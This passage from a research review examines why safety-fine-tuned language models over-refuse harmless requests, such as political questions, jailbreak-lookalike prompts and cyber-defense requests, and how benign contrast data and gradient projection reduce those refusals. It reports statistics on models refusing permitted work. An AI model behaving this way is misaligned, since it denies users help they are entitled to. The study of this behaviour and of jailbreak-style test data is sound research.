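| Label | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| CE | Harmful political prompts with refusals | 32,405 to 40,401 |
| PB | Benign contrasts with the model's own answers | 4,986 |
| PB2 | Nearly the same contrasts, with answers checked by WildGuard | 5,000 |
| SC | General benign prompts and answers from SafeChain, an existing safety data set | 5,000 |
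| SC2 | Nearly the same general prompts, with the model's own checked answers | 4,954 |
| FH | Harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "shoot" in a video game | 11,955 |

Some of the general prompts may not be strictly generic benign data, because they come from a safety data set and the labelling scheme has a category for benign prompts with adversarial wording.

#### How the benign examples affect training

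For harmful prompts, training raises the probability of the given refusal in the usual way. For benign prompts, it penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. At each token of the answer, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

sum over possible next tokens of p₀ × ln(p₀ / p)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for a token and p is the current model's. Suppose that the original model would start a refusal 2% of the time and the current model would do so 50% of the time. If we treat refusing and helping as the only two options, the penalty is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.5) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.5), or about 0.6 nats.

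The contrasts therefore work by restoring the original model's behaviour on harmless political questions. This works because the original model rarely refused them. If a model already over-refused, the same penalty would preserve its false refusals, so a developer would have to supply helpful answers from another source.

#### What the experiment held fixed

López-Ávila and colleagues built each training mixture by joining complete data sets, so adding contrasts left the harmful data unchanged but increased the total. The comparison they describe as having a fixed budget seems to hold constant only the number of passes through the data. In their main test on two models, adding 5,000 contrasts to 45,293 other examples increased both the data and the number of training steps by 11%.

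Two of the paper's mixtures are nearly equal in total size. Both contain the same 40,293 harmful prompts, but one adds 5,000 general benign examples and the other adds 4,986 contrasts. With the general examples, Qwen still refused 53% of the harmless political prompts after 12 passes. The contrasts alone reduced these refusals sharply, according to the paper's plots. This is close to the equal-amount comparison needed to test the missing-counterparts explanation, and the result supports that explanation.

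#### Results on new pairs

The researchers tested the models on 1,539 new pairs, generated in the same way from an earlier set of political prompts. They also tested a second model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table compares runs after 12 passes, with and without the 5,000 checked contrasts. All four runs included the general benign data.

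| Model | Contrasts | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | d' | XSTest safe refused | Unsafe answers on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 90.6% | 53.0% | 1.2 | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 87.8% | 4.6% | 2.8 | 13.2% | 18.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 85.3% | 82.0% | 0.1 | 18.0% | 45.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 81.0% | 28.7% | 1.4 | 19.2% | 44.0% |

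Without contrasts, the R1 model refused nearly the same share of harmless and harmful prompts, a clear case of a topic shortcut. Adding contrasts cut false refusals by 48.3 percentage points in Qwen and 53.3 in the R1 model, while correct refusals fell by only 2.9 and 4.4 points. Discrimination rose by 1.6 and 1.3, which is large compared with the sampling error of about 0.1.

The improvement didn't extend beyond politics. False refusals on XSTest didn't change in Qwen and rose slightly in the R1 model. Unsafe answers on the general tests hardly changed in either model. This fits the missing-counterparts explanation, because the contrasts covered only politics.

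#### General benign data moved the threshold

López-Ávila and colleagues repeated the training for three of Qwen's mixtures with a second random seed. The averages show how differently general benign data and contrasts affected the model.

| Result after 12 passes | Refusals only | With general data | With general data and contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful political prompts refused | 95.6% | 89.8% | 87.4% |
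| Harmless political prompts refused | 63.6% | 31.0% | 1.8% |
| d' on political pairs | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| XSTest safe prompts refused | 70.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Unsafe answers on general tests | 0.2% | 20.6% | 19.0% |
| Approximate d' outside politics | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The general data removed nearly all of the false refusals on XSTest, but the model also went back to giving unsafe answers to about a fifth of the general harmful requests, close to the 26% before any training. The last row combines the XSTest and general safety results, counting every safe response as a refusal. By that rough measure, d' outside politics was about 2.7 before training and stayed between 2.2 and 2.7 afterwards. So outside politics, training on the political refusals mostly made the model more inclined to refuse, and the general data mostly reversed this. On the political pairs, discrimination was much better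 in the run with contrasts than in the run with general data alone.

The runs in this table aren't perfectly matched. The refusals-only run used about 8,000 more harmful prompts than the others, and the answers to the general prompts came from Qwen itself in the middle column but from SafeChain in the last. The source of the answers may explain why XSTest refusals were higher in the last column. In a separate comparison after four passes, switching from SafeChain's answers to Qwen's own lowered XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2%.

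The harmless prompts with alarming words also reduced false refusals on XSTest. But they include all the main kinds of prompt in XSTest, such as words with two meanings and harmless targets, so XSTest wasn't an independent test of them. The paper is inconsistent about their effect on safety. According to its text, unsafe answers fell compared with training on refusals alone, but according to a figure caption, they rose from near zero. A rise is more plausible, since a rate near zero can hardly fall.

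#### Was it the intent or the form of the request?

The training and test pairs came from the same generator, so a model that had learned to answer questions and refuse instructions might do well on both. The researchers had also not finished checking the training and test data for near duplicates. A better test would reverse the forms, with harmless instructions such as "Write a neutral timeline of the policy" and harmful questions such as "What message would best frighten these voters into staying home?"

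It is unclear what the model learned in place of the topic shortcut, but the shortcut did weaken. The two halves of each pair share a topic, so a model relying on topic alone could not have separated them as well as Qwen did.

### Harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, studied a shortcut based on the style of prompts rather than their topic. They took jailbreak-style harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 responses to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They kept the 2,388 prompts for which some but not all responses were harmful, and paired each with one of the model's safe responses. The same procedure with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave 2,488 prompts.

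They then fine-tuned each model on half of its prompts, either the hardest half or a random one. In the mixed runs, they followed each harmful prompt with a harmless one that had jailbreak-style framing, and paired the harmless prompt with a helpful answer from the model. The harmful prompts and their order stayed the same, but the total number of prompts doubled. The table gives the results for the runs that used random halves. The test prompts came from WildJailbreak, except for the ordinary harmless ones, which came from another data set. For d', every safe response to a harmful prompt counts as a refusal.

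| Model and training | Harmful jailbreaks answered unsafely | Harmless lookalikes refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 2.0 |
| Harmful prompts only | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 1.1 |
| With contrasts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 1.9 |
| **3 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Before training | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 1.9 |
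| Harmful prompts only | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% | 1.0 |
| With contrasts | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% | 1.4 |

Training on harmful prompts alone made both models more inclined to refuse and worse at telling jailbreaks from harmless lookalikes. Adding benign counterparts restored most of this lost ability in the larger model and about half in the smaller one, but neither became better at the task than it was before training. Compared with the original models, the models trained on both kinds of prompts mainly gained safety and lost some helpfulness.

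Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary harmless prompts without any harmful ones. This raised refusals of the harmless lookalikes by 10 points at most, so the harmful data must have caused most of the over-refusal. But they didn't train a model on harmful prompts mixed with ordinary ones, so some of the improvement attributed to the contrasts may come from diluting the harmful data or from the extra helpful answers. Adding the contrasts also cut refusals of ordinary harmless prompts by more than half, which suggests they made the models more willing to answer in general.

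The larger model's d' rose by about 0.9 and the smaller model's by about 0.4. With the hardest half of the harmful prompts, the gains were about 0.6 and 0.4. This supports the prediction that contrasts help larger models more, but the comparison includes only two models, and they come from different Llama releases.

The contrasts also reduced refusals less when the harmful data was harder. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they cut refusals of the harmless lookalikes by 49 points with the random half of the harmful data and by 35 with the hardest half. The model trained on the hardest half was safer, though, answering 5.1% of harmful jailbreaks unsafely instead of 7.9%. A fixed number of contrasts may therefore have to offset a stronger tendency to refuse when a developer selects the most difficult harmful prompts.

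### Contrasts with reasoned answers

*FalseReject* covers many more topics, with about 16,000 harmless prompts in 44 categories. It extracted people, places, objects and ideas from toxic prompts in eight existing data sets, including OR-Bench, XSTest and CoCoNot. One language model used this material to write prompts meant to look dangerous but be harmless, and another judged whether they were unsafe. *FalseReject* kept only prompts that at least one of four other models refused.

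The responses are also unusual, because each one separates the safe readings of the prompt from the unsafe ones, answers the safe readings in detail and explains the risks of the others. Training on this data therefore introduces new prompts and a new form of response together.

For standard models, the baseline used 12,000 examples from Tulu 3, a general fine-tuning collection, and the other run added 1,300 of the new prompts. The Tulu data must have contained some refusals, because models trained on it alone were safe on nearly all of AdvBench and refused about half of OR-Bench-Hard. The harmful data was presumably the same in both runs, but the second run's training set was 11% larger.

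| Model | Directly refused, own test prompts | Directly refused, OR-Bench-Hard | Safe responses to SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Tulu only | 42.6% | 55.4% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, with contrasts | 1.2% | 35.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Tulu only | 34.5% | 46.7% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, with contrasts | 0.8% | 22.5% | 94.7% |

Direct refusals almost disappeared on new prompts from the same source, but the models still refused between a fifth and a third of prompts on OR-Bench-Hard. That test wasn't fully independent, since OR-Bench was one of the eight sources. The results for two smaller models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, are less reliable because the paper gives them the same OR-Bench-Hard scores as each other, both before and after, and at least one pair is probably a copying error.

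The scoring can't establish that the models became better at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones, although the table appears to show fewer false refusals with no loss of safety. A response that helps with a safe reading of the prompt and warns about the unsafe one counts as a success on both kinds of prompt, so a model that responded this way to everything would score 100% on both without distinguishing between them.

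*FalseReject* reports a second experiment that trained models on OpenThoughts, a collection of worked reasoning problems, with and without 1,300 contrasts whose answers included long written reasoning. The Llama-3-8B model trained on OpenThoughts alone responded safely to only 17% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, while the one also trained on the contrasts responded safely to all of them. The added prompts were meant to be harmless, so the model must have learned its caution from the answers. The data is useful to developers, but it can't be used to separate the effect of the contrasts from that of the reasoning in their answers. Pairing the same prompts with plain helpful answers would make that possible.

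### Comparing the studies

The table below compares these experiments with the two from earlier sections. The last column gives the share of harmful prompts that the model refused or otherwise answered safely. When a study used several models or tests, the table shows only some of them.

| Study and model | Harmful set fixed? | Total fixed? | Contrasts | Test from the same source? | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
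|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, Llama-3-Uncensored, SFT | Yes | No, much smaller | 248 | No | 96% to 56% | 100% to 97% |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, contrasts in SFT | Yes | Nearly | 250 at most | No | 66% to 47% | 95% to 95% |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, refinement before SFT | No, 500 more | No | 250 | No | 66% to 29% | 95% to 94% |
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 3 70B | Yes | Nearly | 200 | Yes | 64% to 18% | 91% to 87% |
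| *FalseReject*, Llama-3-8B | Probably | No, 11% larger | 1,300 | Yes | 43% to 1% | 95% to 96% |
| *FalseReject*, Llama-3-8B | Probably | No, 11% larger | 1,300 | Partly | 55% to 35% | 95% to 96% |
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, random half | Yes | No, doubled | 1,194 | Yes | 79% to 30% | 97% to 92% |
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, random half | Yes | No, doubled | 1,194 | No | 74% to 40% | 99% to 96% |
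| López-Ávila and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Yes | No, 11% larger | 5,000 | Yes | 53% to 5% | 91% to 88% |
| López-Ávila and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Yes | No, 11% larger | 5,000 | No | 13% to 13% | 82% to 82% |
| López-Ávila and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | No, 11% larger | 5,000 | Yes | 82% to 29% | 85% to 81% |

The experiment with 200 XSTest prompts and Lu and colleagues' fine-tuning run best isolate the effect of the contrasts, because both added too few examples to change the overall mix of data. The political experiment is nearly as good, since it compares the contrasts with an almost equal amount of general benign data. The other studies changed something else that could have reduced refusals, such as the amount of benign data or the form of the answers.

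#### Similarity to the test prompts

Contrasts usually reduced refusals most on prompts similar to the contrasts themselves. The political contrasts removed 91% of Qwen's false refusals on new political pairs but none on XSTest. The reasoned contrasts removed 97% of Llama-3-8B's direct refusals on their own test set and 36% on OR-Bench-Hard. The jailbreak-style contrasts removed 62% of refusals on WildJailbreak and 46% on similar prompts from a different data set.

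Lu and colleagues' results are less consistent. In Qwen2.5-7B, their XSTest contrasts helped about as much on OR-Bench as on XSTest, but in Llama-3-8B they helped only on XSTest.

A test drawn from the same source as the benign counterparts will tend to overstate how much they help with users' actual requests. A developer could reduce this risk by leaving whole topics and prompt styles out of the counterparts and testing on those. If false refusals became less common only on the included topics, the developer would need counterparts for every sensitive topic. If they also became less common on the omitted topics, the model would either have learned something more general or be refusing less of everything. Testing it on harmful prompts about the omitted topics could reveal a general drop in refusals.

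#### Dose

The ratio of contrasts to harmful prompts doesn't predict the size of the effect across studies. Yuan and colleagues used one contrast for every 15 harmful prompts and removed 72% of false refusals, while Xue and colleagues used almost one for every harmful prompt and removed 42%. The models, harmful data and tests all differ, so these figures don't show that more contrasts are useless. None of the comparisons in the table varies the number of contrasts while keeping everything else the same.

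The political data does show that training doesn't need as many contrasts as harmful prompts. It had 40,293 harmful prompts and 5,000 contrasts, or about one contrast for every eight harmful prompts, so 89% of the examples made for the political topic still ended in a refusal. A model that relied only on the topic would therefore refuse about 89% of harmful and harmless prompts alike. Qwen refused 88% of the new harmful prompts but 5% of the harmless ones, so it was using something other than the topic, though that may partly have been the form of the request.

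## Refusals that remain after benign counterparts are added

Adding benign contrasts to training rarely removes all false refusals. After training on matched contrasts, Xue and colleagues' models still refused 52% to 59% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, and the Llama-3-8B trained for *FalseReject* refused 35%. In both studies the contrasts were paired with helpful answers, so wrong labels can't explain these refusals.

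### Fine-tuning on correctly labelled prompts

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on 500 examples: 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 Alpaca instructions with answers, and 100 pseudo-harmful prompts with helpful answers. Half of the pseudo-harmful prompts came from OR-Bench-Hard and the rest from XSTest and PHTest. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary SFT with GOAL, which uses the same data but changes how the model learns from it.

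The table shows how often each model refused the 1,269 OR-Bench-Hard prompts left out of training. The d' values combine these rates with the share of safe responses to 516 harmful prompts, counting every safe response as a refusal.

| Model | Refused, original | Refused, SFT | Refused, GOAL | d', original | d', SFT | d', GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 74% | 34% | 23% | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
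| Llama-2-13B | 80% | 41% | 27% | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 38% | 42% | 30% | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 14% | 14% | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

SFT added harmful and ordinary prompts along with the pseudo-harmful ones, so comparing it with the original models doesn't isolate the effect of the pseudo-harmful prompts. In Gemma, false refusals rose after SFT. A proper control would replace the 100 pseudo-harmful prompts with 100 more Alpaca instructions. The comparison between SFT and GOAL is cleaner because both use the same data. With GOAL, the three older models refused fewer harmless prompts than with SFT and were better at telling them from harmful ones. The difference in refusals held over five random seeds. In Qwen3-8B, the newest model tested, GOAL made no difference on this test, although false refusals on PHTest fell from 5% to 3%.

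Human raters found that Llama-2-7B trained with GOAL needlessly refused 10% of 200 harmless prompts, less than half the rate with SFT. They rated only 76% of GOAL's responses as both helpful and correct, so some of the answers that replaced refusals were poor.

These percentages don't carry over to other studies. Chen and colleagues found that the original Llama-2-7B chat model refused 74% of OR-Bench-Hard, but Xue and colleagues report 4.9%. Xue and colleagues counted responses that contained stock refusal phrases, whereas Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge. Llama 2's refusals usually contain such phrases, so the counting method is unlikely to explain the 69-point gap. The two groups may have used different system prompts, or one of the figures may be wrong.

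### Where the model loses the distinction

Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama-2-7B's hidden states at each of several layers to see where the model separates harmful prompts from pseudo-harmful ones. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random harmful prompt as more harmful than a random pseudo-harmful one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Layer (of 32) | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 | 29 |
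|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

If the scores follow two equally wide bell curves, the AUCs correspond to a d' of about 1.5 at layer 13 and about 0.65 at layer 29. Chen and colleagues suggest that the growing overlap makes it harder for the model to keep harmless prompts on the right side of the boundary.

The refusals could also cause the overlap. The classifier used the hidden state at the prompt's last token, which Zhao and colleagues found mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. Before the new training, Llama-2-7B refused most of OR-Bench-Hard and nearly half of PHTest. Comparing the pseudo-harmful prompts the model answers with those it refuses would help test this. If only the refused ones overlapped with harmful prompts in the later layers, the overlap would be little evidence of what causes the refusals.

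The choice of layers to train affects how often the model refuses. When GOAL was applied to layers 12 to 22, the model refused 23% of OR-Bench-Hard, the same as when all 32 layers were trained. With layers 14 to 24, it refused 38%. The two ranges share nine of their eleven layers, so the difference may come from leaving out layers 12 and 13, which are close to where the classifier did best. But training layer 13 alone left refusals at 47%. The comparison also seems to rest on single runs.

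### Gradient interference

Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of harmful prompts point in similar directions. For Llama-2-7B, ten directions accounted for 78% of the gradients' total squared size.

Part of this concentration comes from the wording of the refusals. When the researchers paired ordinary prompts with the same refusals, the top ten directions accounted for 57%, compared with 29% when the ordinary prompts had helpful answers. Repetitive refusals therefore concentrate the training signal whatever the prompt is about. This fits Kim and Kim's finding that a fixed opening increases false refusals.

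To see how harmful examples could affect a harmless prompt, define the model's preference for refusing it as

m = ln p(refusal) − ln p(helpful answer)

One training step on the harmful examples changes this preference by roughly

change in m ≈ η × (g_harmful · g_refuse − g_harmful · g_help)

Here η is the learning rate and g_harmful is the average gradient of the harmful examples. g_refuse is the gradient the harmless prompt would have if the training data paired it with a refusal, and g_help is its gradient with the helpful answer. If g_harmful aligns more with g_refuse than with g_help, the step makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless prompt. This resembles the kernel argument of Lu and colleagues, except that it compares two possible answers to the harmless prompt.

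A stricter version of this condition held for 70% to 84% of the pseudo-harmful prompts left out of training, depending on the model and the stage of training. But the formula poorly predicted how much each prompt would be affected. When Chen and colleagues took such a step and measured the result, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.24 to 0.37.

#### What the projection removes

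GOAL changes the gradients of the pseudo-harmful examples. It removes the part that lies along the ten harmful directions and trains on what is left:

new g_help = g_help − (part of g_help along the harmful directions)

Removing part of the signal for a helpful answer can make the model more helpful, because that part can raise the log-probability of a refusal even more than that of the helpful answer. Suppose that, along one harmful direction, g_help has a component of 0.4 and g_refuse a component of 0.9. With a learning rate of 1, following g_help in that direction raises the log-probability of the helpful answer by about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and that of the refusal by about 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Training on the helpful answer then makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing the component from g_help avoids this. The condition that makes removal useful held for about 70% to 76% of the pseudo-harmful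 prompts tested.

The second part of GOAL pushes apart the final-layer hidden states of harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts. In Llama-2-7B, false refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 34% to 28% with the projection alone, to 31% with the second part alone, and to 23% with both.

#### Does interference cause the remaining refusals?

The projection does not change the gradients of the harmful examples, so training on them can still make the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts. GOAL's success therefore shows that models can learn more from the contrasts in their training data, but it doesn't show that this effect caused the refusals.

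A more direct test is to weaken that pull by halving the weight on the harmful examples. When Chen and colleagues did this, Llama-2-7B's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell only from 34% to 31%, while the share of safe responses to JailbreakBench's harmful prompts dropped from 96% to 86%. Measured as in the first table, d' fell from 2.4 to 1.6. If the pull from harmful examples, or excessive pressure to refuse, were the main cause of the remaining refusals, halving the weight should have reduced them much more. However, the original model had already had Meta's safety training, and this experiment couldn't undo any interference from that training.

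The researchers also measured the preference m directly on pseudo-harmful prompts kept out of training. In Llama-2-7B it averaged 0.215 before training, −0.093 after SFT and −0.118 with the projection added. Ordinary SFT thus accounted for more than 90% of the shift away from refusing.

In one control, Chen and colleagues removed ten random directions instead of the harmful ones. False refusals rose by 2 to 6 percentage points on all five tests, several times the usual variation between runs. This rise is hard to explain because removing ten random directions should change almost nothing. The adapted layers have well over a million trainable weights, so those directions should contain less than a thousandth of one percent of a typical gradient. Something else may have differed between the runs, which makes the control weaker evidence that the harmful directions are special. Chen and colleagues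 also caution that their analysis doesn't establish interference as the only cause of over-refusal.

### Cyber defenders and claims of authorization

A developer can add benign counterparts for a topic and still miss another cue that predicts refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible example from 2,390 exchanges in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

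Models refused 30.5% of requests containing any of eleven security terms, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused more often when students said they were authorized, for example by mentioning the blue team (the defenders), at 21.8% compared with 11.6% without such a claim. They refused 50% of requests with both a security term and a claim of authorization.

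#### How strong is the keyword effect?

Campbell and colleagues describe requests with and without security terms as semantically equivalent, but they sorted real requests by keyword and didn't match them in pairs. A request that mentions a payload may therefore also ask for something riskier.

The published rates also imply that only about 120 of the exchanges contained one of the eleven words. Those exchanges account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals involved none of the words. By the same calculation, the 50% figure for requests with both cues is based on about ten exchanges.

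Other results suggest that the models responded to more than single words. A classifier that used numerical representations of the whole request predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.83, while one that used only the security terms and authorization claims reached 0.57. The models refused requests about system hardening most often, at 43.8%, though hardening means tightening a system's settings and needn't involve attack vocabulary. They refused no requests for log analysis. This looks more like a shortcut based on the subject of the request than one based on particular words, though the classifier may also have picked up real differences in risk.

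The way the researchers counted refusals may exaggerate the effect. Their program marked a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful explanation of a suspicious file could contain either. In a check of 200 responses, the program counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. If the program overcounted by the same proportion on every topic, the ratio of 2.72 would be unaffected. But such phrases are more likely in answers about malware and exploits, so the true ratio is probably smaller.

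#### Rewriting the authorized requests

To test whether the claims caused refusals, the researchers had a language model remove them while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell (2026) writes in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post for Scale AI, where the study was done, that they rewrote the refused prompts. If they resubmitted only those, the rate could not have risen, and some of the drop may have come from retrying, because a model sometimes answers a prompt it refused the first time. Resubmitting the same prompts with the claims left in would show how much.

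The rewriting could also change more than the claim. In the one example the paper prints, a student wants a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, to train "our cyber athletes". In the rewritten version, the tool is meant to improve "our skills". The model refused the original request and answered the rewritten one.

#### Which contrasts would have helped?

Attackers often pretend to be authorized, so the safety data may contain many harmful prompts that claim authorization. If these claims cause refusals, adding harmless questions about payloads and exploits to the training data wouldn't fix the problem. The model would need to train on harmless security requests that claim authorization, paired with helpful answers.

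Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful security prompts, all refused, and 1,000 harmless ones, all answered. The topic no longer predicts refusal. But if 200 of the harmful prompts claim authorization and only 20 of the harmless ones do, 91% of the prompts with a claim are refused, compared with 45% of those without one. A model trained on this data could learn to treat the claim as a warning sign, even though the data is balanced by topic. If 180 more of the harmless prompts included a claim, both refusal rates would be 50%.

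Nobody outside the three companies knows whether their training data lacked these contrasts, so the study can't show that their absence caused the refusals. The study also included no requests from attackers, so we can't tell whether the models were bad at recognising harm or simply quick to refuse. By Anthropic's own measurements, its small Haiku model has since become much less likely to refuse permitted security requests.

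### Prompts whose harmlessness is disputed

The request for the password tool was legitimate because a student sent it during a competition, but a model can't check that, so a refusal is at least defensible. Some of the refusals that remain after training may likewise be reasonable responses to prompts that test designers labelled "harmless" too confidently.

For OR-Bench-Hard, the share of such prompts seems small. Cui and colleagues had two experts label all 1,319 prompts, and at least one expert flagged 38, or 2.9%. After a second look, the researchers judged most of these difficult but safe, and kept about nine they considered debatable. Even if a model was right to refuse all 38, that would explain only about 3 of the 14 percentage points that remain for Qwen3-8B, and a smaller share of the older models' refusals.

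But this check may be too lenient. The experts agreed on just over 97% of the prompts, which is what we would expect if they never flagged the same prompt. Two experts who differ that much on which prompts are suspicious may both have missed others.

Labels in other data sets are less reliable. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) compares new human judgements with the original labels in WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and harmful prompts. People agreed with the label for 72.5% of the prompts, judged 15.2% harmful despite a safe label, and judged 12.3% safe despite a harmful label. The paper describes the 15.2% as a share of the safe prompts, but the three figures add up to 100%, so it is probably a share of all prompts. If so, people considered more than 15.2% of the prompts labelled safe to be harmful. They judged prompts harmful despite a safe label more often for jailbreak-style prompts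 (18.7%) than for plain ones (7.0%), so this disagreement is a bigger concern for tests built from harmless jailbreak lookalikes.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) includes examples of annotators disagreeing because some labelled the prompt instead of the response, because the policy didn't cover hypothetical requests, and because they had different views about sexual content. Clearer instructions could reduce the first two kinds of disagreement. The third would remain, and a developer would have to choose which view the model should follow.

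#### Labels that depend on context

Some prompts are harmless only in a particular setting. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built 30 scenarios, such as translation tasks and magical worlds, and wrote 20 prompts for each. Every prompt is safe within its scenario, but many would be unsafe outside it. Qwen2-VL, a model for images and text, refused about 70% of the prompts on average, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with more than 60%.

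Some of these refusals may not have been mistakes. According to the paper, a model received the scenario only with the first prompt. After that, it received only the new prompt and up to four of its own previous responses. By the twentieth prompt, it might have had little evidence of the setting that made the request safe.

Scoring rules can create disputed cases too. In the same paper's test of single prompts, DeepSeek-R1 fully or partially refused about 13 of 340 safe ones. Six of the 13 asked for private details of fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's social security number. The scoring rules count saying "I don't know" as a partial refusal, even though the number doesn't exist. When a model refuses only a few percent of the prompts, rules like this can account for much of its score.

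Al Hasan and Biswas found high agreement between judge models on over-refusal, but this doesn't show that the refused prompts are harmless. The judges only classify whether a model has refused, and the harmless label comes from the test itself.

### Comparing the possible causes

More than one cause may operate in the same model. For each cause, the table lists an observation that supports it and a finding that would count against it.

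| Possible cause | Supporting observation | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few contrasts | With only 100 pseudo-harmful training prompts, the three older models in the GOAL study still refused 34% to 42% of OR-Bench-Hard after SFT | Refusals stop falling as a developer adds more contrasts of the same kinds |
| Contrasts on the wrong feature | The political contrasts of López-Ávila and colleagues did not reduce refusals on XSTest | Refusals are as common on cues that the contrasts cover as on other cues |
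| Gradient interference | The projection alone cut refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by 6 to 11 points in the three older models | The projection no longer helps once random directions are properly controlled for |
| Similarity from pretraining | Separating hidden states before SFT cut refusals with the fine-tuning data unchanged | Remaining refusals are no more common on topics that the base model represents as close to harm |
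| Limited capacity | Contrasts restored more of the lost discrimination in Gupta and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model than in their 3-billion one | The smaller model catches up when it gets more contrasts or longer training |
| Disputed harmlessness | Annotators often reject the labels in WildGuardMix, and at least one expert flagged 2.9% of OR-Bench-Hard | Refusals are just as common on prompts that every reader considers harmless |

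After training on contrasts, Qwen3-8B in the political experiment and Llama-3-8B in *FalseReject* refused very few new harmless prompts from the same source as their contrasts. Neither run used a gradient projection or a separate stage to pull the hidden states apart. Models of this size can therefore learn to answer most harmless prompts of a given kind, despite any interference or similarity they start with. Both tests may have been easy, but the difference from the OR-Bench-Hard results still makes poor coverage the most likely explanation for many of the remaining refusals.

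The other political model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, still refused 29% of the harmless questions after training on the same contrasts as Qwen3-8B. The two models have similar numbers of parameters, and the contrasts matched the test equally well for both, so neither size nor coverage explains the difference. Their earlier training may have led them to represent political requests differently, or R1-Distill-Qwen-7B may understand the questions less well.

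The effect of having too few contrasts is harder to separate from the effect of having contrasts on the wrong features, because adding contrasts usually adds variety too. A researcher could train two models on the same harmful prompts and give each 1,000 contrasts. The first model would get 100 contrasts for each of ten cues, such as a word, a topic or a claim of authorization. The second would get ten contrasts for each of 100 cues, including the first model's ten. If ten contrasts are enough to stop a cue from triggering false refusals, the second model should refuse far fewer harmless prompts than the first across all 100 cues. If ten are too few, the first model should do well on its ten cues and the second should do poorly on all 100. Repeating both runs with GOAL's projection would also test the interference explanation, since any wasted training signal should matter most when a cue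 has few contrasts.
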